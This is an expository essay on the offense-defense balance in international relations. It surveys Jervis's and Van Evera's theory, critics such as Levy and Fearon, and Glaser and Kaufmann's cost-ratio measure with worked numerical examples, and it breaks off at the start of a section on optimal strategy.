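# Measuring the Offense-Defense Balance, and the Critics of Offense-Defense Theory

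## What the offense-defense balance is and what it is meant to explain

In international relations, the offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, when other things, above all the two sides' resources, are equal. Offense-defense theory is the family of claims that this balance affects arms races, alliances and the likelihood of war. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, lists applications ranging from ancient China to the outbreak of the First World War and the Yugoslav conflicts of the 1990s.

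Suppose every state on a continent sits behind walls that the guns of the day cannot breach. An invader would need a huge army and several years to take a few towns, so a ruler who hears that the neighbors are raising troops can safely wait and see. If the walls were gone and the same states had armies that could reach a capital in three weeks, waiting would be dangerous even if the rulers were no greedier than before.

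The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave this intuition its most influential form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, where he wrote that the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an opponent's army and seize its land than to protect one's own. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, concedes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, and uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual. Most claims of offensive advantage are comparative in this way.

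Jervis used the offense-defense balance to explain when the security dilemma is severe and when it is mild. The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But the navy Britain needed before 1914 to keep its shipping lanes open was also strong enough to raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies. No authority stands above states to guarantee their promises, so Germany had to consider what the fleet could do, whatever Britain intended. Two states that only want to keep what they have can therefore arm against each other, and even fight.

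In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance and on distinguishability, meaning whether states can tell forces suited to attack from forces suited to defense.

### From easy conquest to war

Jervis asked two questions about the balance, and they bear on different dangers. One is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If fifty cents is enough and one state adds a dollar's worth of arms, its neighbor answers with fifty cents, the first state answers that with twenty-five, and the exchange tapers off after the two have spent a total of two dollars. If an adequate answer costs a dollar fifty, each round is bigger than the last and the race has no natural stopping point. Real budgets are not this mechanical, but the example shows why Jervis expected arms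 races when offense is cheaper than defense and a stable equilibrium when defense is cheaper.

Jervis also asked whether a state does better to strike first with the forces it already has or to absorb the enemy's attack. The gain from striking first, called the first-move advantage, matters most in a crisis, when each side may attack only because it fears that the other is about to.

Van Evera uses a numerical example to argue that the first-move advantage is larger when conquest is easier. Suppose a surprise attack would take a state from half its enemy's strength to twice its enemy's strength. If attackers need a three-to-one superiority to conquer, neither side can conquer the other before or after the strike, so surprise achieves little. If they need only one and a half to one, the same strike turns a state that could be conquered into one that can conquer its enemy.

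Preventive war follows the same logic over years instead of hours. A state that expects to decline relative to a rival has a "window" in which it is still strong enough to fight. When conquest is hard, the state can let the window close, because it will still be able to defend itself when weaker. When conquest is easy, a modest shift in relative strength may decide whether the state survives, and attacking now is also more likely to succeed.

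Van Evera gives ten explanations in all, and several of the others concern what states want and how they bargain. Easy conquest tempts even fairly benign powers into opportunistic expansion, a point Van Evera traces partly to George Quester's 1977 book *Offense and Defense in the International System*. It also pushes frightened states to expand for defensive reasons, because their present borders will not hold and they start to want a mountain range or a buffer province. When conquest is easy, a small gain can also help a state make a larger one, so states resist each other's gains more fiercely.

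Diplomacy gets rougher too. A fait accompli is a move made without warning that leaves the other side to accept the result or fight over it. States have more to gain from such moves when each gain counts for more, and their rivals respond more harshly for the same reason. Negotiations fail more often, because cheating brings greater benefits and each side needs more proof that the other is complying. That proof is also harder to get, because governments guard their plans and forces more closely when a leaked secret could lead to their country's conquest. Secrecy can itself lead to war by hiding preparations for surprise attack, letting each side underestimate the other, and keeping bad plans from people who might have spotted the flaws.

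Van Evera's list also includes arms racing, for reasons beyond Jervis's dollar-for-dollar comparison. If the opening weeks decide a war, factories and reservists that take months to mobilize are of little use, so states keep large standing forces instead. In 1913 General Joseph Joffre called for a bigger French standing army, arguing that a war would be decided before the reservists had mobilized, which would take three to four weeks. Jervis, citing Quester, argues that quick wars also leave no time to find allies after fighting starts, so states have to form alliances in peacetime and diplomacy becomes more rigid.

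Van Evera's last effect is that offensive advantage reinforces itself. States buy more of whatever works, so they buy offensive forces. They also stand by reckless allies they cannot do without, and help reaches threatened allies too late. Van Evera admits one effect in the opposite direction. When conquest looks easy, states that want to preserve the existing order rush to each other's aid, because a neighbor's fall would endanger them next. He judges that the self-reinforcing effects outweigh this one, but nobody has quantified the comparison.

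All ten effects can arise from a mistaken belief that offense is strong, as in the standard illustration, the First World War. Bismarck's wars of German unification had been short and decisive, and Europe's leaders before 1914 expected the next war to be the same. They signed up allies in advance, armed heavily, and believed that whoever mobilized first could wreck the enemy's mobilization. Trenches and machine guns then proved them wrong. Jervis adds that everyone knew mines, submarines and coastal fortifications made it hopeless to attack a fleet in its harbor, so at the start of the war the fleets prepared to defend themselves while the armies rushed at each other. The governments and the crisis were the same on land and at sea, but the beliefs about attack differed. This evidence for the theory is suggestive, but Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, complains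 that the First World War has had to serve as both the main source of the hypotheses and their main test.

Fearon also doubts part of the reasoning. Because war is costly, two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, and Jervis and Van Evera seldom explain why easy conquest would stop them from finding it. Easy conquest might even make governments more careful. A king can fight over border fortresses for years without risking the throne if defense is strong, but wars tend to end in total victory or total defeat when offense is strong, and a ruler may be unwilling to take that risk. Van Evera replies that the argument seems sound as deduction, but that very few policymakers in history have given offense dominance as a reason for caution. That is a fair point about what leaders have said, though a leader can be deterred without leaving a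 record of it.

Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and finds that they fare worst when offense has an intermediate advantage. Deterring an attack then takes heavy armament, and the wars that do break out are long and destructive. When offense is very strong, war is likely but tends to be smaller, shorter and less destructive. States do best when defense is strong. If the model is right, knowing that the balance has shifted toward offense is not enough to tell whether states are worse off. A measure would also have to show where the balance started.

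### Why the balance is not the balance of power

An attacker can win because it has more resources. If a state of a hundred million people overruns a neighbor of two million, its victory is very weak evidence about whether attacking is easy, since the small state might have held out comfortably against an opponent its own size. Van Evera's measures of the balance therefore refer to a target with comparable resources, or to the resource advantage an aggressor needs.

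Even people who know that the offense-defense balance differs from the balance of power sometimes confuse the two. Fearon objects to the common claim that tanks gave offense the advantage in the 1930s and that only Germany noticed. If one army learns to use a new weapon before the others do, he argues, its chances of winning go up, but this is a change in the balance of power. To learn how tanks affected the offense-defense balance, one would have to compare attack and defense when both sides use tanks well. In the 1970s and 1980s, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had plenty of tanks, the conventional wisdom was that the defense had the advantage.

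The distinction matters because the two kinds of change should affect the risk of war differently. Fearon's argument relies on the "bargaining range", the set of settlements that both states prefer to attacking. Suppose two equal states divide territory worth 100. Each expects a war to leave it with 50 but to inflict losses worth 10, so each will accept any peaceful share above 40. Every division that gives the first state between 40 and 60 therefore keeps the peace. If the first state grows stronger and expects 70 from a war, while its rival expects 30, the peaceful divisions give the first state between 60 and 80, a range exactly as wide as before.

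Go back to equal strength and suppose instead that whichever state attacks gains an extra 5 by doing so. Each now insists on at least 45, and the range shrinks to the divisions between 45 and 55. With an attacker's bonus of 10, only an exactly equal split survives, and with anything more there is no division that both would rather accept than attack. Fearon conjectures that a narrower range makes bargaining more likely to fail. A shift in power need not narrow it, while a gain for offense can. (It need not always do so: a change that merely makes defending more painful, without making attack more attractive, leaves the range alone.)

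### Why the balance is not distinguishability

Whether attack is easy is a separate question from whether an observer can tell attacking forces from defending ones, which is called distinguishability. A fortress is plainly defensive because it cannot be moved into another state's territory, and that remains true even when new siege guns can destroy it. In that case, offense has the advantage even though the forces are easy to tell apart. Diplomats at the interwar disarmament conferences were arguing about distinguishability when they debated which weapons were offensive and which were defensive.

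Jervis crosses the two variables to get four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety arm and act like aggressors. | The security dilemma operates, but states can often find compatible policies. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. An aggressor's purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. |

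Jervis thinks that most of history resembles the top right cell, because fortifications and obstacles usually favor the defender, but the mobile armies behind them can also attack. Europe before 1914 comes closest to the top left. Yet Jervis writes that the bottom right world would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if leaders had understood their weapons. The same years fall in opposite corners of the table depending on whether one goes by what people believed or by what the technology allowed. The second placement is a little awkward, because Jervis says elsewhere in the article that for most of the time between 1871 and 1914 nobody could have separated offensive from defensive forces in Europe.

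### The level of war at which the balance applies

Military writers divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels. The tactical level covers single battles and engagements. The operational level covers campaigns, which link battles across a theater. The strategic level covers the war as a whole, including who holds which territory when it ends. Van Evera uses "offense" to mean strategic action, the taking and holding of territory. Most of the theory depends on that meaning, because a government deciding whether to go to war wants to know what it can seize and keep.

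An advantage at one level of war does not always carry over to another, so a statement that some weapon "favors the defense" is incomplete unless it specifies the level. Tactically, the defender is usually better off, firing from cover at people who have to cross open ground. But after Germany took part of France in its opening advance in the First World War, this tactical advantage protected the invader's gains, because the British and French had to cross the open ground to retake the land. Similarly, Egypt covered its 1973 assault on Israel with anti-aircraft weapons, which work only against planes that come to them. Attacks can also serve a defender. A concentrated French armored reserve could have defended France in 1940 by attacking the German columns that came through the Ardennes.

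### What the critics dispute

Critics of offense-defense theory ask whether the balance is well defined, whether anyone can measure it, and whether it explains war. Lynn-Jones, who is broadly sympathetic to the theory, observes that its supporters and critics have often talked past one another. This is partly because they don't keep these three questions separate.

Critics complain that scholars include different things in the balance. Van Evera includes diplomacy, so a reliable ally counts as an advantage for the defense. Fearon replies that the theory then comes close to claiming that war is less likely when states act to avoid it. Even with an agreed definition, the balance would be hard to measure, because several technologies change at once and the same weapon can help one state attack and another defend. Fearon considers it virtually impossible to determine the overall balance from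 a period's weapons and doctrines, and proposes to infer it from how long and how decisive the period's wars were. Using this measure, Fearon finds that European wars between 1648 and 1914 were less frequent when offense was stronger, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

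## Competing definitions and the charge that the concept is vague

Van Evera and Fearon look at many of the same European wars, but Van Evera's reading supports offense-defense theory and Fearon's contradicts it. Fearon traces much of this disagreement to how the balance is defined. Van Evera counts diplomacy as part of it, and nearly all the support he finds in the nineteenth century comes from Britain's diplomatic opposition to would-be aggressors before 1870 and Bismarck's afterward.

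The political scientist Jack Levy had warned of this problem in 1984, in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology*. He found earlier writers using one phrase for at least five things: how easy it is to conquer territory, what characteristics weapons have, how much attackers must spend compared with defenders, how many troops attackers need for each defender, and how much a state gains by striking first.

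### What each definition would measure

Ease of conquest is the most natural meaning of the offense-defense balance. It could be measured by how much land attackers take and what they lose in taking it. But Jervis's wording combines destroying the other side's army with taking its land, and an attacker can do one without the other. Napoleon reached Moscow in 1812 without destroying the Russian army. Conquest also depends on which side is stronger, so a list of successful invasions may mostly be a list of cases in which the attacker was much stronger.

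Quincy Wright, whose *A Study of War* appeared in 1942, suggested measuring the balance through a "historical audit" of whether violence had proved useful for changing political arrangements. Levy, in a passage Fearon quotes, objects that a balance measured this way cannot explain why aggressors succeed, because the measure is based on their success. It could still help explain how often wars happen.

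Other writers classify weapons as offensive or defensive. Biddle (1989), in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, reports that they usually treat mobility as the sign of an offensive weapon, so tanks and heavy artillery are offensive, while machine guns, mines and barbed wire are defensive. One could then count what each army owns. A few items are easy to classify. Lynn-Jones mentions bridging equipment, which is of little use except to an army crossing rivers in enemy territory.

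Most military equipment is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart predicted in the 1920s that mechanized armies would fight quick offensive campaigns. By 1937 he thought mechanization had helped the defense more, because motor vehicles could rush machine guns and demolition teams to wherever the enemy attacked. Germany's victories of 1939 to 1941 then made his second forecast look poor. The classification depended on a guess about how armies would use their vehicles, which nobody could have determined by counting them.

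A definition in terms of resources, such as Jervis's dollar-for-dollar comparison, avoids having to classify weapons as offensive or defensive. But military budgets aren't divided into attack and defense, since the same brigade can do both.

It is also unclear whether to compare total costs or the cost of the next purchase. Suppose a defender has spent $1 billion fortifying a border, and an attacker would need $3 billion of forces to break through. Defense is much cheaper in total. But if the attacker buys another $100 million of artillery and the defender has to spend $150 million on deeper shelters to be as safe as before, offense is cheaper for that purchase. The temptation to invade should depend on the total cost, and an arms race on the cost of the next purchase. Calling offense "cheaper" without specifying which cost is meant leaves unclear which of these to expect.

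Another definition of the balance is the incentive to strike first, which is Jervis's first-move advantage. It can conflict with ease of conquest. Suppose two states are separated by an ocean, and each keeps all its bombers in the open on a single airfield. Neither could land an army on the other's shore, so conquest is close to impossible, yet whichever state sends its bombers first can destroy the other's on the ground. The choice of definition matters in such cases because defense has an enormous advantage when the balance is measured by ease of conquest, while offense does when it is measured by the incentive to strike first.

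### When the definition already contains the answer

Levy also argues that the strike-first definition produces a tautology, a claim that is true because of its wording alone. Offense-defense theorists argue that an offensive advantage gives states an incentive to strike first, which makes crises more dangerous. But if "offense has the advantage" means that states have an incentive to strike first, the claim becomes "when states have an incentive to strike first, they have an incentive to strike first," and no crisis could count as evidence against it. A historian who explained the mobilizations of 1914 this way would be restating that leaders were in a hurry without explaining why.

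If offensive advantage means ease of conquest, the claim that it rewards attacking first could be false. A researcher would have evidence against the theory if they found two neighbors that could easily overrun each other, but neither gained anything by attacking first because both armies needed weeks of visible preparation.

If someone defines the balance as the incentive to strike first, the claim that offense dominance increases that incentive is true by definition. They can still ask whether arms races or wars are more frequent when the incentive is large.

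Fearon makes a milder version of the same charge when he objects that Van Evera counts diplomacy as part of the balance. He adds that diplomacy may be a response to technology. Governments that fear a new offensive weapon may ally against anyone who uses it, and governments that feel safe behind good defenses may not help a threatened neighbor, as some did not in the 1930s. A composite score that combines weapons and diplomacy hides this connection because the two parts offset each other.

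Lynn-Jones gives an awkward example from Van Evera's coding. Before the Second World War, Germany exaggerated how far diplomacy favored aggressors, while other powers exaggerated the military strength of the defense. Van Evera lets the two errors cancel and codes the period's beliefs as close to reality, although virtually all of them were mistaken. The political scientist Richard Betts called the whole construction a "gross megavariable". Van Evera replied by challenging critics to find errors in the coding and pointing out that the theory passes many empirical tests. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because a critic can accept every individual score and still deny that it makes sense to add them up.

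### How nuclear weapons reverse the predictions

Before 1945 a state usually had to beat an enemy's army before it could do great harm to the population behind it. With nuclear missiles it can destroy the cities without defeating the army. If this ability counts as offensive, which seems natural given how destructive it is, then nuclear weapons gave offense an overwhelming advantage and the theory predicts frequent war. Most strategists expect the reverse, because a state that can answer any invasion by destroying the invader's cities makes invasion pointless. The ability to destroy a population therefore deters war, unlike the ability to take territory, which invites it. Levy concluded that hypotheses about earlier warfare cannot simply carry over to the nuclear age, because "offense" no longer refers to the same ability.

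Defenders of the theory have mostly responded by changing which capabilities they call offensive and defensive. According to Biddle, George Quester counts the ability to hit an enemy's nuclear forces as offensive and the ability to hit its cities as defensive. Most proponents agree that nuclear weapons shifted the balance heavily toward defense. These labels are consistent as long as the balance concerns the taking of territory, but they can sound perverse. A missile that can destroy a city counts as defensive, while a shield that protects a city may count as offensive if it lets its owner attack without fear of retaliation.

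Whether a weapon favors offense or defense also depends on how it is deployed. Fearon points out that nuclear bombers crowded onto exposed airfields reward a surprise attack, while nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate do not. As with tanks, Fearon's test is to suppose that both sides use the technology well. This may not always produce an answer. For some technologies, the best reply to an offensive deployment might be another offensive deployment, and the best reply to a defensive deployment might be another defensive one. The technology would then favor neither offense nor defense, and the balance would depend on which pattern the states had fallen into.

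Relabeling nuclear weapons as defensive also creates a new problem. If large nuclear arsenals are the clearest defensive advantage on record, the states that had them should not have needed an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union did avoid fighting each other directly, as predicted, but Lynn-Jones observes that they also ran a vigorous nuclear and conventional arms race, which seems to contradict the theory.

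### Levy's ratio and Fearon's difference

Levy preferred to define the balance as the smallest ratio of attacking to defending forces that an attacker needs to overcome an enemy defending its positions. (The military's three-to-one rule is a rough estimate of this ratio.) If attackers needed three soldiers for each defender in one century and two in the next, the balance moved toward offense. This definition keeps the offense-defense balance separate from the balance of power because it measures the forces an attacker would need, whether or not any attacker has them. It also doesn't refer to striking first, so researchers can use it to test whether easier attack creates an incentive to do so.

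Levy would use the ratio only to compare one period with another. Attackers have nearly always needed superior numbers, so a dividing line at one to one would classify almost every period as favoring the defense and would not help historians distinguish between them. Comparison also requires less evidence, since a historian can know that siege guns made fortresses easier to take without knowing how many besiegers were needed for each defender.

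The ratio is less stable than it looks, though. Liddell Hart held that attackers need a great superiority only where the defender has enough troops to man the whole front. Where the line has gaps, a much smaller force can get through and strike from behind. If so, two wars with identical weapons could have different ratios because one border was longer.

Levy concluded that the umbrella concept of an offense-defense balance is "too vague and encompassing to be useful in theoretical or historical analysis". A survey of eight centuries of warfare reinforced this judgment, because historians' classifications of the balance often conflicted. But Levy thought some of the components might be useful on their own.

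Fearon defines the balance by what a state expects to get out of a war. Let A be the state's expected utility from attacking its rival, which is the probability-weighted value of the possible outcomes minus the costs of fighting. Let D be its expected utility from defending against the rival's attack. Anything that raises A − D shifts the balance toward offense. Suppose attacking is worth 20 to a state and defending is worth 50, so A − D is −30. If a new weapon changes the values to 25 and 45, A − D rises to −20, and the balance has moved toward offense even though the state would still rather be the defender.

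This definition covers influences that a troop count would miss. Until European states organized regular supply for their armies, a king had to pay his soldiers at home but could let them live largely by plunder abroad. Before going to war with Spain in 1667, Louis XIV remarked that it was more convenient to send his army into Spanish lands than to keep feeding it at his subjects' expense. Plunder made attacking cheaper relative to defending, without any new weapon. Medicine that saves wounded soldiers, by contrast, makes war less deadly for both sides. If it raises A and D equally, the balance does not change, but war may still become more likely.

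Fearon stresses that A − D shows only the direction of a change. The −30 and −20 in the example are not amounts of defensive advantage, since they also reflect how badly the leaders want territory and how strong the two armies are. To isolate a weapon's effect, one must hold those factors fixed and compare A − D before and after the weapon is introduced. The same weapons can also shift the balance toward offense for one state in a pair and toward defense for the other. Suppose new weapons do more damage to towns wherever the fighting happens. An autocracy may then see more reason to fight on someone else's land, while in a democracy the damage may make citizens fight harder for their own.

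This definition does not match Fearon's practice of measuring the balance by the length and decisiveness of wars. An innovation that made stalemates rarer, and total victory and total defeat more common, equally for attackers and defenders, would shorten wars but leave A − D unchanged. Fearon admits this, and replies that many users of the concept would call such an innovation offensive anyway. That is reasonable for testing what those writers claim, but Fearon's result for European wars since 1648 may then be about decisive warfare in general rather than any advantage of attacking over defending.

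### Replies to the charge

*Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (Lynn-Jones, 1995) defends a definition of the balance based on technology alone. The balance is the amount a state must invest in offense to offset an adversary's investment in defense, given the weapons available at the time. This definition excludes diplomacy, which removes the near-tautology in Van Evera's version. Because new weapons spread fairly quickly among the major powers, the balance can also have a single value for the whole international system, which suits a theory about how often wars occur across that system. The balance depends on the price of weapons as well as on new inventions, so if tanks favor offense, cheaper tanks favor it more.

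Lynn-Jones returned to the subject in 2001 and compared measuring the offense-defense balance to measuring inflation. A consumer price index relies on a somewhat arbitrary basket of goods and accounts poorly for improvements in quality, but people use it because it shows trends. Lynn-Jones imagined measuring the balance through a yearly exercise at the US Army's National Training Center in California. The defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on troops and any non-nuclear weapons at current prices. The attacking commander gets more money in each repeated trial until the attackers win a chosen share of the time, such as 90 percent. The amount they needed is that year's measure of the balance, and a higher amount means a stronger defense.

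The technological balance is defined clearly enough for someone to design a way to measure it. However, an exercise in which a unit captures a position in the California desert can reveal only a tactical advantage, and nobody can run it for the armies of 1740. Lynn-Jones also accepts that skill, politics and relative power, which the exercise holds constant, may matter more than technology in real wars, in which case the technological balance might affect states only when it is extreme.

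Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, concede that the theory's foundations are underdeveloped but argue that critics have exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure. They define it as the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's, estimated for one pair of states at a time. They acknowledge that this might draw new criticism.

A researcher can avoid vagueness within a single study by choosing one meaning, stating it and keeping to it, and several of the meanings above are clear enough for that. But the researcher then cannot use evidence from work that used a different meaning. If wars are frequent when striking first brings an advantage, it does not follow that they are frequent when land is easy to take, as the example of the bombers on either side of the ocean illustrates. Critics have to be just as careful. Jonathan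 Shimshoni argued that inventive commanders can almost always engineer an "offensive advantage", whatever the technology. Fearon replied that Shimshoni means a good chance of winning, which is a matter of power, and that one would also have to consider how well inventive commanders can engineer a defense.

Settling on one definition would make the theory as a whole less appealing. Much of its appeal is that a single variable seems to explain wars, arms races, alliances and even the size of states, and no single definition in use clearly does all of that. By 2001 Lynn-Jones was recommending that theorists stop looking for a single definition and treat offense-defense theory as several theories, each with its own variable and predictions. Levy had reached a similar conclusion in 1984, when he rejected the overarching concept but kept some of the narrower ideas grouped under it.

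## Defining the balance as a ratio of costs

Glaser and Kaufmann choose one meaning of the offense-defense balance, the relative cost of attacking and defending, and try to specify it well enough for different analysts to estimate the same number. If a defender invests X in its forces, and an attacker would have to invest Y to be able to take the defender's territory, the balance is the cost ratio Y/X. A larger ratio means a greater advantage for defense. For example, if a state has spent $10 billion on its defenses and its neighbor would need $30 billion worth of forces to take its land, the ratio is 3.

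The cost ratio is close to Levy's ratio of attacking to defending troops, but it can also include minefields, aircraft and concrete, which are hard to account for in a head count. Fearon doubts most other attempts at measurement, but he is persuaded that such a ratio makes it unnecessary to classify weapons, at least for a single pair of states. Unlike Fearon's own A − D, a cost ratio can be interpreted on its own. A ratio of 3 means that the attacker has to outspend the defender three to one.

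### From the ratio to the outcome of an attack

To forecast whether an attack would work, Glaser and Kaufmann divide the attacker's relative resources by the balance. A result of 1 is the break-even point. If the attacker has twice the defender's resources and the balance is 3, the result is 0.67, so the attacker has only two-thirds of what it needs and the attack should fail. The result isn't a probability, and an attacker that far short might have almost no chance of winning.

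Dividing in this way keeps the offense-defense balance separate from the balance of power. If the attacker's economy doubles, the result rises to 4/3, or 1.33, and the attack should succeed even though the balance is still 3. A new weapon that halves the cost of attacking would lower the balance to 1.5 and also raise the result to 1.33. But the two changes would have opposite effects if the weaker state attacked the stronger one across similar terrain. The result for that attack starts at 0.5/3, or 0.17. The stronger state's growth would cut it to 0.08, while the new weapon, once both armies had it, would raise it to 0.33.

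Glaser and Kaufmann also leave military skill out of the ratio, so anyone forecasting a real war needs to make a further adjustment if one army is much more skilled than the other.

### Specifying the war

Lynn-Jones points out that the offense-defense balance depends on the military scenario under analysis. An analyst therefore has to describe a particular war, starting with what the attacker wants, before calculating the cost ratio. A state might be able to take a border province with forces that cost 1.5 times the defender's, but need to spend five times as much as the defender to take the whole country, because its supply lines would get longer and more of the population would fight back. If the state wants only the province, the relevant ratio is 1.5.

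The analyst must also set an acceptable cost of fighting, which is what the attacker loses by using its forces, as distinct from Y, the price of building them. A government can often reduce one by accepting more of the other. Suppose an army could take the province with 300,000 troops and 20,000 deaths, or with 200,000 troops and 80,000 deaths. A government that tolerates the higher toll needs a third fewer troops, although the weapons and terrain are the same. If the analyst did not hold acceptable losses fixed, the balance would appear to shift toward offense whenever a more ruthless leader took power.

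What counts as "required" also depends on the chance of success the analyst chooses. Van Evera (1998) specifies "a given chance" of conquest when measuring the advantage an aggressor needs. Glaser and Kaufmann's Y needs the same qualification, because forces that give an attacker an even chance of success cost less than forces that give it nine chances in ten. The choice of threshold may not matter much, provided the analyst uses the same one in every case.

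Finally, the ratio refers to whole wars, not battles. Imagine 100,000 defenders spread evenly along ten sectors of a front, and an attacker that needs a local advantage of three to one to break through. It can send 30,000 troops against one sector and use another 40,000 to keep the defenders elsewhere from moving, so attacking seems to take fewer troops than defending. But if the defender's reserves arrive, the attacker has to guard its supply roads, and the war goes on for another year, holding the territory at the end might take 250,000 troops. The force ratio is therefore 3 for the battle, 0.7 for the front on the first day and 2.5 for the war. Only the last helps a government judge whether it would keep the territory it took.

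### The optimality assumption

Glaser and Kaufmann judge the balance as if both sides chose the best forces and strategies available to them. Without this optimality assumption, the effects of a general's blunder would be mistaken for effects of the weapons.

Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so the calculation is a small strategic game. Suppose a defender can spend $100 million on either forts or a mobile reserve, while the attacker can rely on siege artillery or armored columns. The columns can drive around forts but do badly against a reserve that counterattacks. The table gives invented figures for what the attacker would have to spend to win.

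| | Attacker uses siege artillery | Attacker uses armored columns |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender builds forts** | $250 million | $180 million |
| **Defender keeps a mobile reserve** | $220 million | $300 million |

If the defender builds forts, a sensible attacker uses columns and pays $180 million. If the defender keeps a reserve, the attacker uses artillery and pays $220 million. The defender does better with the reserve, so the balance is 2.2. But suppose the defender built forts and an old-fashioned attacker shelled them at a cost of $250 million. A historian who looked only at what happened would conclude that the balance was 2.5, partly because neither army saw what columns could do.

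### Two balances in every dyad

Glaser and Kaufmann calculate the ratio separately for each dyad, a pair of states that might fight each other. Geography, nationalism and the attacker's aims vary too much between pairs for one number to cover them all. In 1940 the German army could drive into France, but to reach Britain with the same weapons it would have had to cross the Channel.

Even a single dyad has two directional balances, because attacking may be easier for one state than for the other. A directional balance is the cost ratio when a given state attacks, and multiplying the two gives the compound balance. In one of Glaser and Kaufmann's examples, the directional balances are 1/2 and 6, so the compound balance is 3. In another, both are 3, so the compound balance is 9.

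A hypothetical pair of neighbors, Highland and Lowland, shows why one would multiply the two ratios. Highland can conquer Lowland with forces costing half as much as Lowland's, but Lowland would need six times Highland's spending to conquer Highland. Suppose Lowland has $60 billion worth of forces and Highland wants only to be safe from them. Highland could hold its mountain passes for $10 billion, a sixth of Lowland's spending, or remove the threat by conquering Lowland for $30 billion. Multiplying one half by six gives a compound balance of 3, which means that defending costs Highland a third as much as conquering Lowland.

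If Highland had the $60 billion instead, Lowland would need $120 billion to defend itself and $360 billion to conquer Highland, again three times as much. So when the compound balance is above 1, defending is the cheaper way for both states to be secure, however different their positions are. This is true even for Highland, which can attack for half of what Lowland spends, because it can defend itself for a sixth. When both directional balances are 3, a state facing $60 billion in forces can defend itself for $20 billion but would need $180 billion to conquer its rival, so the case for defending is even stronger.

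If the same forces can attack or defend, the compound balance also determines whether both states can be secure at the same time. Highland needs at least a sixth of Lowland's forces to hold the passes, and Lowland is safe as long as Highland has less than half of Lowland's forces. Any level in between leaves both secure, and the top of that range is three times the bottom. With directional balances of 3 and 3, the range runs from a third of the rival's forces to three times as many. But if the directional balances were 1/2 and 1.5, the compound balance would be 0.75 and no level would leave both secure, because Highland would need at least two-thirds of Lowland's forces to defend itself and Lowland would be in danger once Highland had half.

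In Jervis's arms race, fifty cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense. Each directional balance is therefore 2 and the compound balance is 4, so each full round of buying is a quarter the size of the last. If the compound balance were below 1, each round would be larger than the last. Lynn-Jones remarks that Glaser and Kaufmann's balance is very similar to a measure of how intense the security dilemma is between two states, and the compound balance fits that description well.

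Glaser and Kaufmann admit that the theory cannot settle every case. Lopsided dyads like Highland and Lowland are difficult because the compound balance can favor defense even when one state cannot afford to defend itself. If the two have equal forces, Highland can conquer Lowland. Lowland needs twice Highland's forces to be safe, and it may never get them if it is no richer than Highland. Highland could help by keeping its army small, but Lowland would have to trust it to keep it small. In contrast, when both directional balances are 3, equal forces leave both states safe by a wide margin, and neither has to rely on the other's restraint.

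Compound balances close to 1 are also hard to interpret, because errors in the two estimates multiply. Suppose both directional balances are estimated at 1.2, and each true value could be 25% higher or lower. The estimated compound balance is then 1.44, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.81 to 2.25, so an analyst couldn't tell whether defending was the cheaper way to be secure.

All this advice is for states that want only security. If Highland wants Lowland's fields, the number that matters to it is 1/2.

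### Leaving out the first move

Glaser and Kaufmann calculate the balance as if neither side gained from moving first, whether by mobilizing, alerting its forces or striking. Their main reason is that moving first can help either side, including a state that wants no territory and is only trying to position its troops before it is invaded. They also leave out alliances, which Van Evera includes.

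Suppose the balance is 3 and the defender has $100 million worth of forces, so the attacker needs $300 million. If the attacker destroys 40 percent of the defender's forces in a surprise raid, $60 million worth remain and the attacker needs only $180 million. If the defender sees the invasion coming and destroys 40 percent of the attacker's forces first, the attacker has to start with $500 million to have $300 million left. With the same weapons and terrain, the ratio could be 1.8 or 5, depending on who strikes first. An analyst who included first moves would have to know how the war would begin before giving the balance a value.

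This makes the ratio cleaner but leaves out crisis instability (the pressure to strike first), and explaining that instability was much of the theory's appeal. The cost ratio could be 3 in a very dangerous crisis or in a calm one. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, observes that policy debates still use the idea of an offense-defense balance to discuss crisis instability in East Asia and the possible first-move advantages of cyber weapons. People in those debates could not use the cost ratio to judge how strong the pressure to strike first is.

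The two variables are easier to use together than separately. If two states have equally expensive forces, a first strike makes conquest possible only if it destroys at least 1 − 1/r of the victim's forces, where r is the cost ratio. With a ratio of 3, that is two-thirds of them, which would be hard to achieve in a surprise attack. With a ratio of 1.5, it is one-third. The analyst still has to find out how much a first strike would actually destroy.

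Fearon writes that a lower cost ratio makes attacking more attractive relative to defending if attackers can mobilize somewhat ahead of their opponents. Between two equal states, a fall in the ratio from 3 to 2 does not make conquest possible for either, but it becomes dangerous when one side can bring twice as many troops to the border in the first weeks. Glaser and Kaufmann assume this possibility away, which removes one of the main reasons leaders would care about the ratio.

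Even so, keeping the concepts apart seems right. A response about cyberattacks, published on the scholarly forum ISSF, separates relative cost, relative efficacy (the payoff per unit of effort) and first-mover advantage. Researchers can combine separate measurements later, but they would find it very hard to separate cost from surprise in a single score. However, a study using only the cost ratio can explain little about July 1914.

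### Whether the best strategy predicts what states do

Fearon accepts the optimality assumption for judging how a technology affects the balance, but he would predict how states behave from the doctrines they actually have.

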